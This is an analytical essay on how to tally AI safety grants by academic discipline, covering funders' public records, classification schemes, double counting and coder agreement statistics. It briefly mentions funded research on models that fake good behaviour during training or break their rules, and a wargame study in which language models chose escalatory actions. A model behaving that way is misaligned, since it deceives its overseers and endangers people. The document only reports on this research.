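# Measuring the disciplinary composition of AI safety grant portfolios

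## What a tally of disciplines counts

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Foundations and individual donors fund much of this work through grants to research organisations, university laboratories, policy groups, training programmes and individual researchers. A grant portfolio is all the grants that one or more funders made in a stated period. Its disciplinary composition is the share that goes to each discipline, meaning an academic field with its own training, methods and journals, such as computer science, law or philosophy.

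### The funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from an online grant platform, puts its AI safety giving at $409 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. Other funders gave much less in 2025: Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, gave $60 million; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave $35 million; and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic gave $30 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller. According to EA Funds, its parent organisation, it made more than 820 grants from 2017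 on, worth just under $35 million in total, before it closed in August 2026 and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

The bulletin's 2025 figures total about $566 million, 72 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money appears in two rows. Even so, any tally of "AI safety funding" for 2025 mostly reflects one organisation's choices.

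The choice of funders also affects which subjects the portfolio covers. Ten philanthropies back Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), which offers $10 million for community-led work on AI in education, labour and the economy, and the "humanities, arts, and culture". Manifund's table omits Humanity AI. Adding it would bring in new subjects, but perhaps fewer new disciplines than the headings suggest. The humanities heading includes protecting artists' work, and a grant for that might not pay any humanities scholars.

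### Why people argue about the mix

The argument for including many disciplines is that computer scientists often struggle to foresee what their systems will do once people use them, and that colleagues from political science, philosophy or law could help. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) sets out this argument and then examines more than 100,000 technical AI papers, inferring each team's disciplines from data about its authors. It finds that teams made up only of computer scientists dominate the research on societal concerns. One explanation the paper offers is that computational social science has grown into a hybrid field, so a team may now be doing social science without a social scientist on it. If so, counting authors' disciplines could understate how much social science a team does.

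*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a different kind of complaint, about which harms and what sort of evidence the field admits. Over the six years it covers, AI safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers, yet none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities. Those percentages measure the topics of papers, which can change without any change in who does the research.

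A funder can reply that the tilt toward computer science is deliberate. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) argues for funding on the grounds that machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, can already clarify and reduce the risk of AI pursuing goals that no one gave it. It also sets a high bar for purely conceptual proposals. If this view of the problem is right, a portfolio heavy in computer science is sensible. Counting grants can't settle whether the view is right, but it can show how far the money tilts if the count is of disciplines, and most tallies count something else.

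### Discipline, agenda, cause area, activity

Every grant has a cause area, which is the funder's heading for the problem, such as AI risk or biosecurity. Every grant also pays for an activity, which may be research, advocacy, or field-building (training, fellowships, events and infrastructure). A research grant usually has a research agenda, a line of work defined by its problem. Interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network) and evaluations (testing what a model can or will do) are two examples. The research uses the methods of one or more disciplines.

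Funders' headings mix categories of different kinds. EA Funds says its new fund focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance, with field-building and forecasting in support. The first two are broad families of agendas, field-building is an activity, and forecasting is a method. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* focus area combined technical, strategic and policy work with efforts to get more people to do such work. This is a fine way to run a foundation, but it means that a chart of grants by heading doesn't show how they divide among disciplines.

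Five grants from the Long-Term Future Fund show that the properties do not always occur together. Fund managers Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described the grants in the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024.

| Grant | Cause area | Research agenda | Activity | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Clymer, $1,500 for computing time | AI risk | How models generalise instructions | Research | Computer science |
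| Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, $40,000 to turn blog posts into an academic paper | AI risk | Interpretability and model steering | Research | Computer science |
| Alignment Ecosystem Development, $99,330 for websites and other infrastructure | AI risk | None | Field-building | None |
| Robert Miles, $121,575 for videos and outreach | AI risk | None | Communication | None |
| Anonymous, $17,000 | Biosecurity | Security of new biotechnology | Research | Unclear |

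The five grants total $279,405. Computer science receives 15 per cent of the money and two of the five grants. Excluding the two grants that have no discipline raises its share of the money to 71 per cent. Zhang and colleagues picked these grants because they found them interesting, so neither figure describes the fund as a whole. But the difference between the two figures comes entirely from a decision about which activities to count, and a reader who saw only the final percentage would probably not know about that decision.

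Counting research agendas can be just as misleading. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas in five clusters, including finding inputs that make a model break its rules, erasing dangerous knowledge from a model, testing whether models fake good behaviour during training, and building benchmarks for interpretability. The resulting grants could look varied when sorted by agenda but would be nearly uniform by discipline, because almost all of this is experimental work on language models. Even the area named "black-box LLM psychology" consists of questions about whether language models have stable preferences and which rules they will break.

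A standard diversity measure makes the contrast plain. The effective number of categories is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

N equals the number of categories when their shares are equal, and it falls towards 1 as a single category comes to dominate. Suppose the money is split evenly among all 21 areas, so that N is 21 by agenda. If a generous coder assigns the conceptual area to philosophy, the theory of why models generalise to mathematics, and the other 19 areas to computer science, then N by discipline is 1 / [(19/21)² + (1/21)² + (1/21)²], or about 1.2.

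Tallying by heading can also produce the opposite error, where several disciplines are counted as one. In a separate call for AI governance and policy, Open Philanthropy listed technical governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law and strategic analysis. That single heading covers work for engineers, lawyers and scholars of international relations.

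### Where standard classifications help, and where they don't

Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades by keeping separate lists. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian and New Zealand Standard Research Classification (ANZSRC)* (2020) has one list for fields, which are knowledge domains or methods, one for socio-economic objectives, and one for types of activity, from pure basic research to experimental development. Its fields correspond to disciplines, and its objectives are close to cause areas. But the scheme covers only research and development, so its activity list has no code for a YouTube channel.

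The international standard is the OECD's Fields of Research and Development (FORD). The UN Statistics Division's *Fields of Research and Development classification (FORD)* lists 6 broad fields and 42 sub-fields, which group research mainly by subject matter. Most of the sub-fields date back to the OECD's *Revised Field of Science and Technology (FOS) Classification in the Frascati Manual* (2007), where computer and information sciences are 1.2, law is 5.5, political science is 5.6, and philosophy, ethics and religion are 6.3. Its drafters admitted that no scheme could satisfy everyone and called theirs a compromise. AI safety fits FORD poorly in at least three places.

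AI governance is the study and design of rules, institutions and agreements for AI. A paper on the liability of AI developers belongs in law, and one on treaties belongs in political science. A paper on tracking AI chips might go to computer science, or to electrical engineering, where the OECD puts hardware. A coder in a hurry can put all AI governance work in 5.9, "other social sciences", but that category covers anything interdisciplinary, so readers would learn very little from it.

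Forecasting has no disciplinary code of its own. Statistics comes under mathematics, but a footnote assigns applied statistics to the field it is applied to, which doesn't settle where to put forecasts about the future of AI because that is not a field. Forecasting could also be classified under economics or psychology. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $68 million, three-year renewal for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the trajectory of AI and is adding programmes on its economics. That grant must cover at least two sub-fields, but the announcement doesn't give the split between them.

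Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it takes for a system to have goals and act on them, uses ideas from logic, probability, decision theory and philosophy. A coder could justify classifying it under 1.1 (mathematics), 1.2, 5.2 (economics) or 6.3. Manifund lists a Corrigibility Research Fund with at least $200,000 to award in 2026. Researchers could study corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, from any of those four sub-fields.

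The standard rules probably undercount philosophy more than any other discipline. The OECD excludes ethics "related to specific subfields" from 6.3, the category that covers philosophy, so AI ethics is presumably counted as computing. The Australian scheme explicitly places *Fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems* under human-centred computing, as the University of Southern Queensland's page for that category shows. A tiny share for philosophy in a portfolio may therefore reflect the classification rules rather than the funder's priorities.

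Finer categories only partly solve the problem. The Australian scheme has 1,967 fields. Griffith University's *ANZSRC 2020 Fields of Research Codes* lists a whole group for artificial intelligence, but most technical safety research would fall into that one group. The Australian Research Council's *ANZSRC Review Outcomes Paper* (2020) reports that two years of consultation produced no viable change to the scheme for work that crosses disciplines. Users can give a project several codes or divide it among them.

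### One grant, coded three ways

In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund began a $40,680 grant to Gabriel Mukobi, then a master's student in computer science at Stanford. The money was for nine months of tuition, in support of "technical AI safety research focused on empowering AI governance interventions".

A coder who gives weight to "technical" in the grant description will choose computer science, and one who gives weight to "governance" will choose political science. A third might focus on "tuition" and decide that the grant is for field-building and has no discipline to record. The third coder has a good case. Zhang and colleagues write that some fund managers doubted the proposed research directions but did not treat the doubt as critical, because they saw the grant as a way to build skills and a career.

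The result of coding by affiliation depends on when the coder checks, though the method looks easier. Mukobi earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford, which would place the grant under computer science. He finished in March 2024, three months early, and his website from about that time lists him as a research fellow at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and an incoming doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. A coder who searched for his employer that spring would have filed the same grant under policy research.

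Mukobi lists three papers at workshops of NeurIPS 2023 and two under review at ICML (one paper is in both groups). Both are machine learning conferences, which again suggests computer science. But *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the workshop papers as a brief for policymakers. In the study, language models made military and diplomatic decisions in a simulated wargame. The most escalatory model was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the brief, filed it under "Geopolitics and International Security". The same research therefore counts as computer science if classified by the workshop, but as political science if classified by the institute. The grant may not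 have funded all of this research, since NeurIPS held its workshops in December 2023 and some of the work very likely began before the money arrived.

If discipline means method, computer science is the best single answer here, and "governance" describes the purpose. The Australian lists would record both, with computer science as the field and governance as the objective, but a tally with a single column would omit one of them.

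### What each kind of evidence stands in for

A tally of disciplines is meant to show which methods researchers used in the funded work. Nobody observes this directly across thousands of grants, so analysts use grant descriptions, recipients or publications instead.

Grant descriptions are used as a proxy for intentions. Zhang and colleagues explain that grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund usually supplied the line about a grant's purpose when they applied. Applicants have good reason to use words that the fund likes. Still, descriptions cover more grants than any other evidence, even though public records have gaps.

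A tally of disciplines uses recipients' degrees and departments as a proxy for the methods they know, but the link can be weak. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) was written entirely by academics in computer and information sciences, whose experience ranges from controlled experiments to ethnography, the close observation of people in their own setting that is most associated with anthropology. If grants were coded by affiliation, one to that team for ethnographic fieldwork would count as computer science.

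Publications represent finished research in the form that some scholarly community accepted. They are the closest record of the methods used, but they appear months or years after the award and may have several funders. Counting them also leaves out work that never becomes a paper, such as the videos Robert Miles made with the largest of the five grants in the table.

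## What public grant records contain and leave out

Funders publish grant lists mainly to show donors and applicants what they support. None of the funders below records a grant's discipline. Open Philanthropy's entries had five fields: grant title, organisation name, focus area, amount and date. The focus area is a cause area, so a coder has to infer the discipline, mostly from the title.

### The fields in a record

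Some grant titles are enough to identify the discipline. "Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits", a $615,000 grant to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is cryptography and therefore computer science. Other titles, such as that of the $5.4 million "Oxford AI Governance Initiative", don't specify a discipline. SeedAI's $1.6 million is for general support, which covers whatever the organisation does, so its title doesn't indicate methods. In a run of 25 Open Philanthropy entries from around early 2025, four have titles of that kind ("General Support" or "Operating Expenses"), and they account for 37 per cent of the listed money. Another entry, for a University of Texas project on AI safety and computational complexity theory, has no amount, so a tally by dollars would give it zero weight.

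From 2012 to mid-2025 the funder wrote a short summary for most grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. For example, Open Philanthropy's summary of an $863,143 grant to Princeton University named the project's leader, Arvind Narayanan, and its product, a benchmark for AI research and development. A coder can look up Narayanan's department and make a fair guess at the methods behind the benchmark. Newer grants have no such summaries, so coders have the least text for the years with the most funding. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, since 2023 most pages about grants to individuals have also omitted the person's name, which makes it hard to code those grants by training or employer.

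The Long-Term Future Fund's database lists the grantee, the amount and a one-line summary. For some grants, the fund managers also wrote up their reasons, including details the database has no field for. The fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy for "the learning-theoretic AI alignment research agenda". The grant covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half, so it would be wrong to credit Kosoy's papers to a single funder. But the fund has posted no narrative report on grants made after March 2024, so this source, too, is unavailable for later grants.

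The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a grant's purpose, which is often just "General support", and the receiving charity, which may differ from the organisation that does the work. For the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international dialogues, the receiving charity is FAR AI, a technical research organisation. Coding grants by legal recipient would therefore misclassify the forum's diplomatic work as computer science.

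Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers a programme in which chosen experts, called regrantors, each have a budget to give away. Each row of its table lists a date, a regrantor, a project and an amount, and the regrantors often add their reasons. A project funded by several regrantors has several rows. For example, Forethought, which researches the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors in February 2026, so it has five rows. All five are listed under 2025 because the programme's 2025 cycle runs into the middle of 2026. A coder who counted rows by the listed year would record five strategy grants in 2025 instead of one project funded in 2026.

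Tax filings are the fallback for American funders that publish nothing. Candid, a nonprofit that compiles grant data, describes how it uses them in its *Grants data fact sheet*. The filings have little descriptive text and can take six months to two years to reach Candid after the funder files them. When the text is too vague to code, Candid gives the grant the recipient organisation's code, so a philosophy grant to a university with an empty description would count only as a grant to a university. Outside the United States, Candid relies mostly on what funders choose to report and doesn't know what portion of grants that represents, so the Swiss funder Macroscopic, for example, could easily be missing.

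### Trace

Manifund has combined many of these lists into a database called Trace, which opened in August 2026 with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants. Manifund reports that by 1 November it had grown to $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants and 800 funders. The added grants average roughly $1.75 million each, compared with about $620,000 for those in the database at launch, so a few very large awards or estimates probably account for much of the growth.

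In late August Manifund listed 25 sources for Trace, two of them still planned. They include the databases of Coefficient Giving, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, US tax filings, and disclosures by recipients. Their quality varies a good deal. Vipul Naik, whose Donations List Website is one of the sources, asked Manifund to warn users that the site's data is preliminary and not fully vetted. Another source is an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so an award listed there is weak evidence that the grantee received all the money.

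Trace also contains lump estimates, which Manifund enters when a funder doesn't report its donations, on the principle that a rough number is better than a blank. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund that tries to fill urgent gaps, Trace lists $47 million in total but itemises only 9 per cent of it, leaving about $43 million with no project attached. The fund says it has made more than 150 grants, but Trace has 49 records for it. Lump estimates are fine for estimating total funding but useless for estimating how it divides between disciplines.

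The database includes many grants unrelated to AI because Manifund copied some funders' entire lists. Animal welfare is the largest unrelated category that Manifund has pointed out, and its coverage is patchy because Manifund wasn't trying to make it complete. An analyst who didn't filter out these grants would count fields such as veterinary science as part of the AI safety portfolio. AI software assigned most of the cause-area tags needed for filtering, and Manifund warns that the tags may be wrong.

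### Withheld grants

Bergal and colleagues report that 52 grantees, with $1.41 million between them, asked the Long-Term Future Fund to leave their grants out of a report covering $13.0 million. How much could that distort a tally? Suppose a discipline has a share s of the published money, and a fraction h of all the money is hidden. Its true share must then lie between two limits:

s(1 − h) ≤ true share ≤ s(1 − h) + h

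The lower limit applies if none of the hidden money went to the discipline, and the upper limit applies if all of it did. Here h is about 0.11, so if computer science received 60 per cent of the published money, its true share would be between 53 and 64 per cent. That error is tolerable, but if philosophy received 2 per cent of the published money, its true share could be anywhere from just under 2 to nearly 13 per cent.

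The 52 recipients are hard to identify. If each had one grant, the average was about $27,000, compared with roughly $39,000 for the rest, which suggests they were more likely to be individuals than organisations. Some may have been planning to leave a job and not wanted their employer to find out, but that is conjecture, and even if true it wouldn't reveal their disciplines.

The public record of the fund's whole history is also incomplete. The fund's public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while a payout chart in EA Funds' page data has 823 worth $35.5 million. For 2025, the two sources match to the dollar.

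Coefficient withholds grants for different reasons, which suggest that some subjects are more likely to be hidden than others. It says it keeps a grant private in rare cases, where publicity could endanger a grantee or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal environments. Open Philanthropy's older page said more bluntly that some grantees work on contentious political issues and that their opponents could use the information to prepare. The hidden AI grants therefore probably lean towards policy, and the disciplines most likely to be undercounted are political science, law and the study of particular countries such as China.

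That guess is uncertain for two reasons. The policy applies to all of the funder's cause areas, so most of the contentious grants might concern something other than AI. A secret policy grant may also pay for lobbying, in which case it funds no research and belongs to no discipline.

### Grants that appear late

Delay is a bigger problem than secrecy. Coefficient usually publishes an entry within a few months, but it sometimes waits for the grantee to make an announcement, so the list for any recent year keeps changing. In the summer of 2026, Manifund counted 226 Coefficient grants for 2025, worth about $400 million. Its newer count has 232 grants worth $409 million, with 189 in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324.3 million) and 43 in the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund ($85.0 million). Totals can also fall. The GCR fund's 2025 total dropped from $97.0 million to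 $85.0 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

Even the newer count, 189 grants for the entire AI fund, is hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's own statements. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the technical AI safety team alone gave $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. Part of the explanation may be that one entry can cover several grants. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* reproduces an entry that combines three grants to three host organisations, all for Owain Evans's research on whether models have situational awareness. The entry's title names only one of the hosts. Its text gives the total as $408,971, but its amount field, which the funder updated in September 2025, lists $444,000.

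Grouping affects the number of grants but shouldn't affect the dollar totals, and those don't quite match either. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. If that excludes governance and policy, and if the $409 million is complete, only about $58 million remains for everything else in the two funds. That may be correct, but the remainder would also be small if many policy grants were missing.

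The gap is very large for 2026. The two funds list 88 grants worth $286.9 million, but Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion over the year and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund identified three large awards that were missing from the database: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Together they total at least $240 million, about as much as the Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists for the year.

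Suppose computer science has half of the $286.9 million on the lists. With another $240 million hidden, h is 0.46 and the true share could be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent, which makes the published share nearly useless. In this case, however, the missing projects are known. If a coder assigns Resolution and Redwood to computer science and the Tsimerman institute to mathematics, computer science rises from 50 to 71 per cent and mathematics gains about 2 points. The recent lists therefore probably understate computer science, and they may omit most of the money for mathematics. This inference is firmer than the one about policy because it rests on named grants, although other late grants could shift the shares in the opposite direction.

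Late entries can also create false trends. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a tally of giving within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, first reported a steady decline since 2022. Readers then supplied figures from more funders, along with an estimate that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. With these data added, it concluded that the apparent decline was wrong. In a chart of disciplines by year, a discipline that receives a few huge grants would likewise seem to shrink in the latest year until the funder added those grants to its database.

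### Grants with no public entry

Some funders publish no grant list at all. The table shows the public lists alongside what Manifund, Coefficient or the funder itself has reported elsewhere.

| Funder and period | Public list | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, two funds, 2025 | 232 grants, $409.3 million | $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building alone |
| Coefficient Giving, two funds, 2026 | 88 grants, $286.9 million | More than $1 billion expected for the year |
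| Long-Term Future Fund, since 2017 | 700 grants, $30.6 million | 823 grants, $35.5 million |
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants | 851 entries, $2.09 million | 1,181 grants, $3.50 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | None | More than $130 million in preparation in June 2026 |

BlueDot Impact is a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026. Its rapid grants average around $3,000, and many go to people early in their careers. Leaving these grants out hardly changes a tally by dollars but could change a tally by number of grants.

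The OpenAI Foundation matters far more, because its expected $250 million is more than an eighth of the roughly $1.85 billion total in the 2026 column of Manifund's bulletin. Besides the safety of AI models, its resilience programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Its missing grants might therefore include biology, public health and psychology, which are scarce elsewhere in the portfolio, but nobody can check this until the foundation publishes a list of its grants.

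The Astralis Foundation, a British organisation with a Swedish sister foundation, hopes to direct about $100 million in 2026 but does not publish totals on its site. Its known grantees include the European team of the Institute for Law & AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. These grantees are better evidence than Coefficient's withholding policy that public records undercount law and international relations, but only three or four are known.

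Schmidt Sciences, which funds academic research, has named 21 projects in a recent round on how models use computing power while they answer. It published no funding total for the round. An analyst can code the projects by discipline and count them, but can't weight them by money.

Some funders support AI safety without making grants to safety organisations. Coefficient now invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default the equity goes to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient has no financial stake in companies its policy work might affect. Depending on how Coefficient records these deals, money that builds AI safety products could appear as a gift to a malaria charity. NVIDIA has promised computing resources that it values at $250 million over five years for safety and security research on AI agents in Britain, but Manifund leaves this out of its table. Computing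 power mostly serves people who run experiments on models, so leaving it out makes the share of computer science look smaller.

### Money that passes through several funders

Gaps in the records make a portfolio look too small, but regranting can make it look too large. In regranting, one funder gives money to another, which then makes its own grants. Bergal and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. If that proportion held for all sixteen months covered by their report, about $5.9 million of the fund's $13.0 million was also part of Open Philanthropy's own giving, and adding the two funders' lists together would count it twice.

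Changing the total also changes each discipline's share. Suppose computer science received 60 per cent of the fund's $13.0 million, or $7.8 million. The transfer from Open Philanthropy doesn't belong to any discipline, so leaving it in raises the total to $18.9 million and lowers computer science's share to 41 per cent, even though the field's funding is unchanged.

To avoid counting regranted money twice, analysts usually delete the first funder's grant to the regranter and keep the onward grants. *Historical EA funding data* did this for Open Philanthropy money that also appeared in EA Funds' database. This is the right choice for a tally of disciplines, because the onward grants are tied to projects. Deleting the onward grants instead can also remove too much money. An earlier tally dropped every grant by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that listed Open Philanthropy as a donor, and so lost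 other donors' contributions to those grants.

Candid uses a blunter rule. When it calculates overall totals, it removes every grant to an organisation that also appears in the data as a grantmaker. It acknowledges that this also removes money meant for the organisation's own work. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million in 2025. BlueDot's two main grant programmes had given away $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, some of it probably from other donors. Candid's rule would remove the whole $25.6 million, including at least $16 million that BlueDot had not passed on through those programmes and could spend on training courses and staff. This would lower field-building's share of the portfolio and raise every research discipline's share.

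Grant money is passing through more intermediaries. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed with about $3.7 million left, it set aside $0.9 million for its successor and planned to send most of the rest through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that pools several funders' money and has outside evaluators recommend grants. A dollar from Dustin Moskovitz could appear under Coefficient, the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightcone Commons before it reached a researcher. Moskovitz also gives directly through Lightcone Commons, and put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Matching these entries requires a list of final recipients, which Lightcone Commons had not published by 1 November.

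Pooled funds raise the same difficulty, even when the records show no transfer. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers that include Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but no one has published how much each gave. An analyst can count the project's own grants once and leave out its backers' contributions where they are listed separately. That doesn't work for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, because its contribution may be included in the lump estimate in Trace.

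## Grant titles and descriptions coded by people

The simplest way to tally grants by category is to read each entry in a grant list and assign it to one. Most people who have done this for AI safety grants worked quickly and alone. Researchers who study US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants take far more care, and their methods include steps missing from the quick tallies.

### From a list to a set of codes

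Coders first choose which records to include. Filtering on the funder's cause area can separate grants to the same programme. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), for example, trains people in machine learning engineering so that they can work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy filed a $223,569 grant for ARENA under its AI focus area, according to Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture*, and a later grant of about $1.04 million under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. A coder who kept only the AI focus area would miss the larger grant.

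The next step is to write a codebook, which sets out the rules for assigning grants to categories. Most coders build on earlier work. *Portfolio analysis of NCI-funded policy implementation science grants (fiscal years 2014–2023)* drew on the codebooks of earlier NIH analyses and on a published typology of policy research. For *Portfolio analysis of NCI-funded implementation science grants studying sustainability of cancer control*, two coders tested a draft on 20 funded applications, discussed their differences and revised the definitions before coding the rest.

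A codebook for disciplines has to specify whether the code records the work's method or its purpose, and whether coders may look beyond the title. It also needs a rule for training grants, such as ARENA's or the one for Mukobi's tuition, which could be coded as computer science or as having no discipline. Either rule works if both coders follow it and readers can see it. Separate codes for "no discipline" and "can't tell" also help, because more research won't find a discipline for a conference venue grant but an hour on the grantee's website may well resolve a title like "General support".

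Two people then code each grant independently, which takes some organising when the portfolio is large. *Community and partner engagement in dissemination and implementation research* used 21 coders, most of whom coded grants from their own NIH institutes. The coders were trained by video, had three "office hours" sessions during the coding, and received emailed notes on the definitions that had caused trouble.

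Last, the coders settle their disagreements. In that study, each pair did this by talking, and a third coder helped when they couldn't agree. The coders of the policy grants also went back to the grant's text.

Coding this carefully requires enough text to read. The 21 coders had full proposals, including the research summary and the budget justification. Two people with a good codebook may choose the same code from only a title such as "Oxford AI Governance Initiative", but they won't know whether it is right.

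### Agreement beyond chance

Coders can measure how much they disagree before they resolve their disagreements. The obvious measure, the percentage of grants on which they agree, overstates their reliability when one category is very common. Two coders who labeled almost every grant "computer science" without reading any would agree almost every time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Beyond kappa* explains, it starts from the observed agreement, pₒ, and the expected agreement, pₑ, which is how often the coders would match by chance if their labels were unrelated:

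κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders sort 100 grants into machine learning and everything else. Each labels 85 of them machine learning, and they agree on 90.

| | Coder B: machine learning | Coder B: other |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: machine learning | 80 | 5 |
| Coder A: other | 5 | 10 |

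If two coders each assign 85 per cent of grants to machine learning and 15 per cent to "other", they would both choose machine learning by chance for 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25 per cent of grants, and both choose "other" for 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 per cent. Expected agreement is therefore 0.745. If the coders actually agree on 90 per cent of grants, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

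The two coders in the table agree on 90 per cent of grants, but on only ten of the 20 that at least one of them placed outside machine learning. Comparing their totals wouldn't reveal this disagreement, because both coders would report a machine learning share of 85 per cent. Depending on how they settle the ten disputed grants, that share could be anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent. This is a small correction for machine learning, but the combined share of all other fields could be as low as 10 per cent or as high as 20.

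Whether an agreement score of 0.61 is good enough depends on the scale used. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* compares two popular scales. A score of 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale but only "moderate" on McHugh's stricter one. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out that Landis and Koch themselves called their cut-offs completely arbitrary.

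The kappa estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is approximately √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ), where n is the number of grants. With 100 grants the standard error is 0.12, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.84. With 20 grants the standard error would be 0.26, so a pilot of that size can help find bad coding rules but is too small to establish how reliable the codebook is.

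When one category is very common, kappa can be low even though the coders nearly always agree, an effect that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls a paradox. This matters for AI safety portfolios because computer science dominates so many of them. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97 per cent of the time, but kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was 0.027.

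Some statisticians consider this a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports Gwet's objection that the observed category frequencies are a poor guide to how often raters would match by chance. For a tally of disciplines, though, the low value is often a good reason for caution. Suppose each coder labels 95 of the 100 grants machine learning, and they again agree on 90. Kappa is now −0.05. All 90 agreements are on machine learning, so there is good reason to distrust the tally for fields such as law or philosophy.

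Kappa is worth calculating separately for each category. If two coders each assign four of 100 grants to philosophy, but only one grant is on both lists, they agree on whether a grant is philosophy 94 per cent of the time, yet kappa for philosophy is 0.22. Both coders would report that philosophy received 4 per cent of the grants, although three of the four grants on each list are missing from the other.

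Coders can make the same mistake, so even a high kappa shows only that they agree. Checking for shared mistakes takes better evidence than the coders had. The nutrition study compared child-care centres' self-reports with direct observation and with documents, and kappa was between 0.08 and 0.34 for the middle half of the questions. The equivalent for grants would be to compare the codes for a sample with the papers the grantees went on to write.

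Coders can agree very closely when the question is narrow. For *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research*, two people decided whether grants concerned blood clots in the veins, and their kappa was 0.95. Deciding on a discipline from a title is harder, so kappa would probably be lower. Many analysts never calculate it. The coders of the cancer sustainability grants didn't, explaining that they had settled every code by consensus. That isn't a strong reason, since both had first reviewed each application independently and could have compared those codes. The people who made the next two tallies each worked alone, so they had no second set of codes to compare.

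### Technical grants by agenda, 2024

In October 2024 an outside analyst, Tom Barnes, spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's grant database. Barnes excluded the policy grants and sorted the technical ones into evaluations, interpretability, robustness, forecasting, field-building and several other groups. Barnes classified most grants by name alone and said there were definitely errors.

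The technical grants for 2024 came to $28 million, of which 68 per cent, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Barnes also found that the yearly total had fallen since a peak in 2022, and that the total excluding evaluations had fallen by about 80 per cent. These figures imply that funding for everything except evaluations fell from roughly $45 million in 2022 to about $9 million in 2024.

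An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the $28 million was a modest underestimate, because the year had two months left and some approved grants were not yet on the website. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the totals for 2022 and 2023, which seriously weakens the finding of a decline. The employee also said that many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The 68 per cent may therefore reflect the timing of that call more than the funder's settled priorities.

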